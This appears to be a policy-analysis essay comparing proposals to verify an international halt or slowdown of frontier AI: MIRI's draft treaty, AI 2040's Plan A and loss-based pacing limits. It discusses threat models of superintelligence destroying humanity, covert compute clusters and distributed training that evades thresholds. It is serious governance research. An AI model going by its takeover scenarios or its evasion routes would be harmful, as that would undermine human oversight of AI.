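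Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whatever the decision-maker did. A treaty that stopped advanced AI research would also stop much of the evidence about where that research leads. Strict monitoring under the reference agreement would avoid this drawback, because research could continue and inspectors might learn more about it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail if the decision-maker is very reluctant to accept a worse result now for a better one later.

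The case for starting with strict rules is good if a covert project could win before anyone has time to tighten looser ones, and if reliable evidence is likely to arrive soon enough to justify relaxing the strict ones. It also requires monitoring that exposes few other secrets, and a rival willing to sign. An expiry date could make the strict rules easier to drop, since they would lapse unless both governments renewed them. But if the evidence was still unclear by then, either government, including one planning to cheat, could end the monitoring by refusing to renew.

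## A worst-case standard: the 2025 proposal to halt superintelligence

Strict rules with an expiry date suit governments that expect to learn in time whether a hidden AI project would be decisive. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think finding out would be too dangerous, because they expect anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods to lose control of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty of unlimited duration in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would go further than the reference agreement by capping training runs as well as making states declare them.

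### A danger to the cheat as well

Scher and colleagues expect everyone to lose if someone cheats and builds superintelligence, whereas most arguments about decisive advantage assume that the cheater wins and only its rivals lose. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they consider creating even one as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

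Governments do not have to share that confidence to accept the argument. The authors write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, while the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This reasoning is closer to weighing expected losses than to pure worst-case reasoning, but when the possible loss is that large, the two approaches usually lead to the same decision. The authors also judge racing to be riskier than a halt. They need this comparison because a strict treaty could lead to disaster too.

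The draft turns this premise into a rule of evidence. Unauthorised AI development above the draft's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors who find a hidden project therefore don't have to show that it could have succeeded.

### From the premise to the thresholds

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. The draft agreement therefore bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about a million dollars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took three times as much computation. The authors do not think models of that size are dangerous. They set the limit lower to leave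 a margin for error, but they still describe it as a gamble.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published many of them for anyone to copy. No treaty could recall the published models, so the draft lets people keep using them but bans training them further with more than 10²³ operations. New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² need no permission.

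These limits determine how many chips an owner may keep outside monitored facilities. The draft sets the maximum at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is a typical cluster for a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. These times assume lower-precision arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier estimates for the reference agreement. If the training cap were 10²⁶ operations, an unmonitored cluster could have 1,600 chips and still need two years to reach it. Much of the difficulty of verifying the treaty therefore comes from its cautious training cap.

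The same reasoning appears in the timetable for bringing existing clusters under monitoring.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster would finish a prohibited run started on the treaty's first day. The IAEA sets its deadlines for nuclear material by the same logic. The timetable does not quite match the treaty's main text, which gives countries only 120 days to find and declare every covered cluster.

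### Controlling the chips

Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but would have to house the chips in declared facilities. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the monitoring and track new chips from the factory to their installation at a declared site. Any plant where the agency could not track the chips would have to stop making them.

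Inside a declared facility, the agency could station inspectors, install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work. It could also require slow connections between chips, since training needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model. If it still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

These rules rest partly on a judgment, made in August 2025, that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so people could safely go on running them. That judgment now looks doubtful, because METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once models can do AI research, a treaty has to control how people use them as well as how they train them, which requires more invasive monitoring.

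### Better algorithms and the ban on research

The limits would also fail if algorithms kept improving. The proposal's starting estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

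It could happen much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Even the lower rate would bring the limit down from 16 chips to one within a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by a factor of nearly ten.

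The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on distributed training and better AI chips, which would make a covert project easier to hide. It would prohibit funding, teaching and publishing research on banned topics. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Epoch AI suspects that most recent gains came from better data, which would be a problem for a ban aimed mainly at algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, accepts that a lasting halt would have to address computing power, algorithms and data together.

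To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, which are manageable numbers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the authors concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers, Scher has since examined more than 20 ways to check compliance, including automated reviews of computer code and international search warrants. Protecting whistleblowers was among the easiest because it requires no new technology.

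The proposal predicts that some progress will occur anyway. The agency would test models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of computation could now achieve, and lower the thresholds if necessary. Its director-general could make an urgent change alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, and each would have a veto, so either government could stop the limits from tightening if it was planning to cheat.

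### What happens when one side suspects the other

Each government would monitor the other with its own intelligence services and promise not to hide anything from the other's satellites. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and asylum for themselves and their families. A country with credible evidence could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

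A challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but allowing one leaves an odd gap in a treaty based on worst-case assumptions about hidden projects.

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could sabotage or bomb the project, and the council would review the attack afterwards. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters and chip-making equipment. In principle, these rules answer Iklé's complaint that a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off, but they would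 be hard to enforce against a nuclear power.

The dispute procedure is also too slow for a large hidden cluster. With 10,000 H100s, a violator could finish a prohibited run in just over a day, well before its explanation was due, so monitors would have to find the chips before the run began.

### The missing probabilities

The draft precisely defines the size of violation that matters, but it gives no detection probability or acceptable rate of false alarms. Instead, it rates detection methods as "very useful" or "somewhat useful" for each cluster size. According to the draft, sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. Detection is uncertain at 1,000 and is expected to become quite difficult below 100. In its note on the thresholds, MIRI acknowledges that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

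So the treaty combines a very strict size limit with a chance of detection that might be low. Suppose intelligence agencies identified 100 equally suspicious sites in one country, and one of them held a secret cluster. Twenty challenge inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it. Under the deterrence condition, that chance would deter cheating only if the gain from cheating were no more than a quarter of the penalty. Whistleblowers and sales records would improve the odds of detection, but nobody has estimated by how much.

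A state could also spread its training over many small sites. MIRI's summary describes simulations by Robi Rahman in which distributed training passed every existing or proposed computing threshold on hardware too small to trigger monitoring. Exceeding 10²⁶ operations would take just under $4 billion of hardware. If they lost no efficiency, 100 sites with 16 H100s each could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about a week, using chips worth about $50 million at 2025 prices. The treaty forbids linking chips in this way, but monitors would still have to detect the violation.

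How much undetected cheating would matter is an open question even within MIRI. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya asks readers what scale of covert evasion would matter, and whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs. The draft treaty avoids the question by treating any breach as potentially fatal.

### What a halt would cost

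Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and hurt industry and financial markets. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They do not estimate what any of this would cost. People could still use existing models, and the agency could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, so the main economic loss would be the better general-purpose models that the treaty would prevent.

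The number of sites is also uncertain and has to be extrapolated from data on AI supercomputers. If 1% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips were in clusters of 50, there would be 4,000 such clusters, whereas the IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Moving small clusters into shared buildings would reduce the number of sites, but somebody would have to find the clusters first. The search would also reach well beyond the AI industry. Under the proposal, inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter's large power supply could conceal a data centre.

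Staff would be expensive. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, reports that inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A thousand inspectors would cost at most $130 million a year if paid like nuclear and chemical inspectors, and at least $500 million if paid like senior AI engineers. But a halt would put many of those engineers out of work, which should make them cheaper to hire. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a monitoring system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

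False alarms could do more damage than any of these expenses. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of computing tasks a day. Even if it wrongly flagged only one task in a million, it would raise at least one false alarm a day on average. If governments treated every alarm as cheating, the treaty would soon collapse, but if they dismissed alarms as faults, a real cheat could use the same excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Such an agreement is especially important under a treaty that requires governments to presume the worst about a violation and permits military strikes.

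### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that demanding more certainty can backfire. Suppose the United States cannot rule out a hidden Chinese cluster and asks for the power and network records of military data centres. China worries that American AI systems could use those records to work out how quickly it can mobilise its computing power, so it hands over less. American officials are now less certain, and opponents of the treaty cite the missing data as proof that verification is inadequate. To satisfy them, the government asks to send inspectors into the data centres, which alarms China further.

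The loop starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets. Daley adds that each attempt to fix one side can make the other worse, and that AI speeds up the process.

The loop can settle or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose the United States asks for 10 more inspections, and China responds by withholding data that the Americans would need five more inspections to replace. If each later demand is also half the size of the last, the total approaches 20 and the two sides can settle there, but if each is 20% larger than the last, the total grows without limit and the talks fail. Daley gives no such numbers, and nobody has measured how strongly governments would react.

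Daley's main remedy, "filterability", would weaken that reaction by separating evidence of compliance from everything else a monitor might learn. Engineers would specify what each monitoring channel could reveal, then test whether secrets leaked through repeated queries or when its data was combined with other sources. The inspected state could then audit how the monitors had handled its data. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a complete system facing a hostile state. Daley also wants joint tests of possible ways to cheat, so that opponents cannot cite every imaginable evasion as a reason to reject the treaty. Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

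MIRI's draft does poorly by this standard. It protects some secrets, since officials would review training code and data on site and could not take storage devices away. But it also requires the Coalition Technical Body to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. This requirement is understandable given the worst-case premise, because any filter might remove a crucial clue, but it also gives each government's intelligence service a steady supply of material about the other's computing industry.

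### Whether inspectors can replace missing technology

Scher and colleagues agree that today's chips are not secure enough to report their own use reliably, and they expect good mechanisms to take two to five more years. Until then, they would rely on physical access. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's earlier work likewise says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately with existing technology.

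Using foreign inspectors is a good answer to the claim that verification must wait for better chips, but it does little to prevent espionage, because it puts more foreigners inside sensitive buildings. The draft tries to limit this risk by allowing more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at military sites. But military sites are where a government would be most likely to hide a project, and verification there would then depend on technology that is not ready. Switching chips off would be safer, since an inspector learns very little from an idle machine, but an army that needs its computers will not agree to it.

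Cankaya offers a better reply to Daley with a design that doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. Devices on a data centre's network cables record a digital fingerprint of every task. The fingerprints go to the foreign verifier, while the data stay in the building. The verifier later picks tasks at random, and the owner has to feed the original data into a sealed system. That system checks the data against the fingerprints and releases only the facts both sides agreed to disclose.

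Random checks work well against a cheat who has to break the rules many times. If the verifier checks one task in 1,000 and a secret project needs 5,000 forbidden tasks, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%. Harack (2026) also argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. But Cankaya's system is still a working draft, and it needs guards and inspections to prevent tampering with the equipment.

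It also works only at sites the verifier knows about. In a discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of the draft, Cankaya accepts that secret data centres are a very important problem but treats them as out of scope. Inspectors looking for them would have to search factories and military bases where there may be no AI to monitor, and fingerprints of computing tasks would not protect what the inspectors saw there. Daley's loop is therefore hardest to escape in the search for hidden sites, which is also where a worst-case standard is most demanding.

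Finally, the authors reply that political leaders who understood the danger would find the will to act and would accept some leaked secrets in order to survive. That may be true of a government that shares their premise, but such a government would also have little wish to build superintelligence in secret. The strict rules mainly protect against governments that doubt the danger and see a chance to win, and those governments have the least reason to let inspectors in. Even if both governments were frightened enough to sign, the treaty is meant to last for decades, and their successors might not agree with them.

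## A tolerance for hidden computing power: AI 2040's Plan A

MIRI's draft treaty would stop anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Plan A, a rival proposal that is also for a deal between the United States and China, is meant to survive even if one of them is secretly running half a million H100s. It appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues published in July 2026.

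Both groups think a race to superintelligence could kill everyone, but they disagree about how to avoid that. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029 and move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. AI companies publish their research, the governments jointly raise a shared limit on AI capability, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Each side also keeps the means to destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapses. The authors recommend this plan without expecting governments to follow it, but they do predict that it would have the consequences they describe.

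Plan A comes close to an expected-loss tolerance. It accepts that some cheating will escape notice because it expects a small covert project to need many years to win. Monitors therefore need to catch only violations that are enormous by MIRI's standards, and they have much longer to do it.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Like Scher and Thiergart, Plan A would track new chips from the factory onwards. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and sales records should lead to many of the others. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, Plan A expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a cheating government puts the remaining 1.5% to the most dangerous use it can.

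AI 2040's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power a competent Chinese effort to divert chips could secure without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if the effort began a year before the deal. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world total. The supplement projects about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the project once it is running.

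These percentages are easy to misread because Astral Codex Ten describes the missing 1.5% as a share of China's own chips, whereas the supplement measures hidden compute against the world's total. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5% of its stock would be 300,000 chips, but 1.5% of the world's would be 3 million.

Estimates of chip smuggling offer a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than 300,000 of them. China could declare smuggled chips under a treaty, but if it didn't, inspectors could not find them from sales records alone. A secret stock of half a million H100-equivalents is therefore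 quite plausible.

### A year's work with too few chips

In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1/400 of the world's total. About half of the total goes to AI research and development, so the open projects have 200 times as much computing power for research.

When the AI Futures Project invited comments, one reader worked out that this covert project reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The pause begins early in 2030, and without it the leading companies would have reached superintelligence in about another year. The reader asked why the covert project takes more than ten years to do one year of work. The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it.

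If the work required a fixed number of chip-hours, one year of work would take 200 years with 200 times fewer chips. The estimate of about 14 years therefore already assumes that the covert project gets a lot of help from published research and from the fact that doubling a laboratory's chips does not double its pace.

Another reader thought that most chips break after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them. Even if only a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 500,000 chips would fall to about 115,000 after 14 years. The project could keep spares, but it would have to divert and hide those too.

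Monitors would also have all that time to find it. AI 2040 says somebody would very likely detect a project of this size, but expresses less confidence in this than in its prediction that none would remain by 2040. The 2040 prediction relies on better lie detectors and on new ways to inspect AI systems without exposing their secrets. If monitors had, for illustration, a 10% chance of finding the project in any given year, they would have a 65% chance of catching it over ten years but only a 27% chance over three. Anything that speeds up the covert project therefore makes it more likely to finish unnoticed.

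The scenario's team doesn't claim much precision. The day after the scenario appeared, Larsen (2026) published *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, which says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Larsen thinks more research could greatly improve the analysis.

### Why the tolerance expires

Hidden chips are tolerable only while their owner is still far from a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten puts that period at "somewhere north of a decade" and concludes that the two countries must get what they want from the deal before the period ends. A treaty that tolerated the same half-million chips for 30 years would be much less safe.

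So the open projects cannot simply stop. In the scenario, they advance through the early 2030s and pause in the mid-2030s, when their AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They then use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Around 2040, once everyone is confident of the solution, governments give aligned AI the final say over dangers such as nuclear launches and coups.

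Time limits the plan in two other ways. First, agreements break down. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lapsed in 2026. Second, as technology improves, the smallest dangerous cluster keeps shrinking and would eventually be too small to find.

One reader asked why governments with enough will to carry out Plan A wouldn't dismantle the factories that make AI chips. The AI Futures Project answered that this might be as good or better. But it added that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little under Plan A, might gain a real advantage if everyone else had stopped. MIRI's halt has the same problem, because a covert project could gain an advantage while others are stopped.

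The reader replied, sensibly, that Plan A fills the world with data centres and robots, and a government that secretly built a smarter AI could try to take some of them over. Larsen reports a related criticism from Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research organisation Forethought. Davidson calls all that extra computing power "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use it to make AI more capable if the rules broke down. Plan A therefore makes a small hidden cluster less useful, but it also makes the race faster if the deal fails.

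### If better methods matter more than chips

The ten-year estimate depends on compute being scarce and important. Anthropic's chief science officer gave some reason to doubt this on 4 December 2026, when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the rate used for the reference agreement, half a million H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days.

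The next day backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute, and wondered whether unmonitored clusters might already be dangerous. Another commenter concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long as its authors thought. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the cost of training AI, pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have taken more compute. He guesses 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one of them. That matters a great deal for a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would need nearly two and a half years instead of nine or ten months. Half a million H100s would need 17 days instead of six.

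Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company may need huge numbers of chips to discover a better training method by experiment, but far fewer to use it. Plan A would publish these methods, so a covert project could skip most of the experiments and would no longer need so many chips.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the covert project has 200 times too little computing power to do the remaining work in a year, and better methods cut the computation required by a factor of g each year. It closes the gap after

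ln 200 / ln g

years. The last column of the table assumes that the project also obtains, at the start, secret methods that make it ten times as efficient.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Safe period | Safe period after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 13 years | 7 years |
| 2× | 8 years | 4 years |
| 3× | 5 years | 3 years |
| 6× | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 16× | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |

This is much cruder than Plan A's model. It ignores the work a project accumulates from year to year, which would shorten the safe period, and chips wearing out, which would lengthen it. Still, the first row comes close to Plan A's date of 2044, and the rows below it show how quickly a safe period of a decade can shrink.

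Plan A's tolerance depends more on slowing research than on finding the last million hidden chips. With 1.5 million hidden chips, the authors' median estimate, the safe period in the first row falls from 13 years to about ten, and would end in 2040, the year the scenario's open projects finish. Raising the yearly gain from 1.5 to 3 shortens the safe period by more than eight years.

Research is currently moving much faster than the first row allows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. MIRI's 16- to 60-fold estimate measures the drop in compute needed to match an existing model, which is closer to a covert project's situation. A reader objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader expects the estimate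 to fall to about the level of earlier studies if those models are excluded.

Under Plan A, governments would be trying to slow algorithmic progress, so neither rate applies directly. But one of the plan's critics doubted that regulators could slow it by more than half. The critic imagined an understaffed American agency trying to work out whether an Indian company had published enough about a new training technique, while rivals were already copying it. Halving the pace doubles every period in the table, so a sixfold yearly gain would leave six years instead of three. The safe period would then end in 2036, shortly after the open projects paused to work on alignment.

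Leaked methods might help a covert project less than this, because many improvements do little for small training runs and become valuable only in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. This effect would limit a university laboratory more than a project with half a million H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in under a day.

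### Whether to publish the research

Plan A recognizes that published methods would help anyone who cheats. It aims for AI to improve mainly through more chips because, as one author said in the discussion, methods spread to covert projects and chips don't. It also predicts that publication will slow research, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors can use immediately.

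Several readers of the AI Futures Project scenario doubted this, because being first is valuable even if others soon follow, and many researchers want to publish. One reader reports that Dean has since accepted, on a podcast, that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation. That is a substantial concession, because regulation is the part that depends on overworked agencies and on governments agreeing on which techniques are dangerous.

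A critic who feared that somebody would discover a far more efficient way to train AI wanted advances kept secret instead. Only researchers with security clearance would learn of them, and Chinese officials would work inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. The authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though they were open to it if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant spotted a bigger problem for verification. Secrecy would not stop the two states most able to run a covert project, because both governments would learn of any breakthrough and could use it in secret.

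A different version of the plan would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve more freely. Its supporters argue that factories and machines are easier to control than ideas, and one of them thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years. The authors rank it among about five plans that compete with their own. But it would reduce the tolerance for hidden chips. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents instead of 200 million, a covert project with 500,000 would have 2.5% of the total instead of 0.25%, and would compete with much weaker open projects.

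### A 6% error in the accounts

Plan A also requires each government to know what the other's declared chips are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a later paper by two of Plan A's authors, proposes that AI companies log every job they run, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. Each company would convert different chips to a common unit, estimate how many were idle, and separate work that makes AI more capable from everything else, such as serving customers or watching for misuse. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%.

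Dean and Larsen say the basic version would not withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat. With additional checks, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even against such a company. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 20% for capability research could really be using 26%. It would still have made most of the promised cut, so the error looks acceptable for the purpose of slowing a company down.

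A 6 per cent error is very large for a treaty. Six per cent of 200 million H100-equivalents is 12 million, or 24 times the size of the covert project in the scenario. A government that could use all of that uncounted computing power for forbidden research would not need a secret site. With 12 million chips, the safe period in the table's first row would fall from 13 years to about five.

No government could count on using the whole margin. Some errors would be honest mistakes in both directions. The chips would also be in known buildings, so inspectors could return with more questions or have the chips switched off, and the next audit would be two weeks away. Plan A supplements the companies' own records with monitoring equipment and resident auditors, although Astral Codex Ten says the equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

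Better equipment would not settle what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the line between it and other work is too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly, and would rather count too much than too little. Two governments could therefore get different totals from the same accurate log. To hold misuse of declared chips to the 1.5% that Plan A tolerates in hidden chips, they will have to agree on a definition and then cut the error to a quarter of the level that Dean and Larsen think auditors can achieve.

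## Limits that tighten with evidence: the proposals of late 2026

In the rough calculation for Plan A, a covert project with half a million chips needs 13 years to catch up if training methods improve 1.5-fold a year, and less than two years if they improve 16-fold. Two governments that disagree about the pace of research will therefore disagree about how many hidden chips are safe. An adaptive standard might still let them sign an agreement. They would start with a loose detection requirement and agree in advance on what evidence would make it stricter.

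### The parts of an adaptive standard

Such a rule has five parts. The table fills them in for the reference agreement, with invented values.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Prediction error of the best declared model on a shared test |
| Trigger | The error falls to 0.72 |
| Stricter requirement | A 90% chance of finding a secret site with 10,000 H100s within three months, instead of a 50% chance of finding one with 100,000 within a year |
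| Time allowed | Nine months from the day both governments certify the result |
| Rule for relaxing | The looser requirement returns after two years in which AI has not speeded up AI research |

The rule for relaxing the standard needs separate evidence. The lowest error anyone has achieved can only fall, so a standard tied to that number alone would never loosen.

The two advisers who put the chance of a decisive covert project at 1.5% and 22% might both accept a rule like this. Given the losses in the earlier negotiation table, the adviser at 1.5% wants the lax standard now, but would switch to the medium one after seeing evidence about 7.5 times as likely to appear if secret gains are decisive as if they are ordinary. The adviser at 22% already wants the medium standard, but could prefer a lax treaty with a good trigger to no treaty.

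The American proposals of late 2026 would limit how fast laboratories develop AI, and none sets a detection requirement for a treaty. A treaty could still use their triggers to set one. When a model crossed the agreed line, monitors would have to look for smaller sites, or find sites sooner, whether or not the laboratories had to slow down. The proposals leave out much of the detail. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" AI means or how it would work.

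### A limit based on prediction error

The measure in the table comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from one simple process, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then test the model on text it has never seen, and its average error is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity.

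The model predicts text one small piece, or token, at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct token a probability of q, the loss for that token is −ln q. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Newer models have scored below 0.8, one of them about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

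Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The post therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The post's example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

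The proposal has a measure, a rough trigger and a condition for moving on, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it doesn't name anyone to judge whether a developer has reached the limit. The condition for moving on may also be hard to meet. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon.

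### Loss is falling seven times faster

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

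This makes a large difference to the invented trigger. A model would take about a month and a half to get from 0.72 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, compared with 11 months at the old pace.

The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research in one model around March 2026. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and loss could go back to falling slowly. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The blog's author doubts that this explains the graph.

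Less than a year of data from one company is not enough to settle which account is right. A treaty would do better to set its trigger at a level of loss, which a model either reaches or does not, than at a rate of improvement, which depends on where an analyst decides the trend changed.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number, and a cap on it could push them towards more dangerous methods.

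Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, according to oaoage, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score, 137. A trigger set at a loss of 0.88 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model.

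A loss trigger could fail in the same way when the stakes are higher. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Those systems could then build smarter ones while the pretraining loss stayed above the limit.

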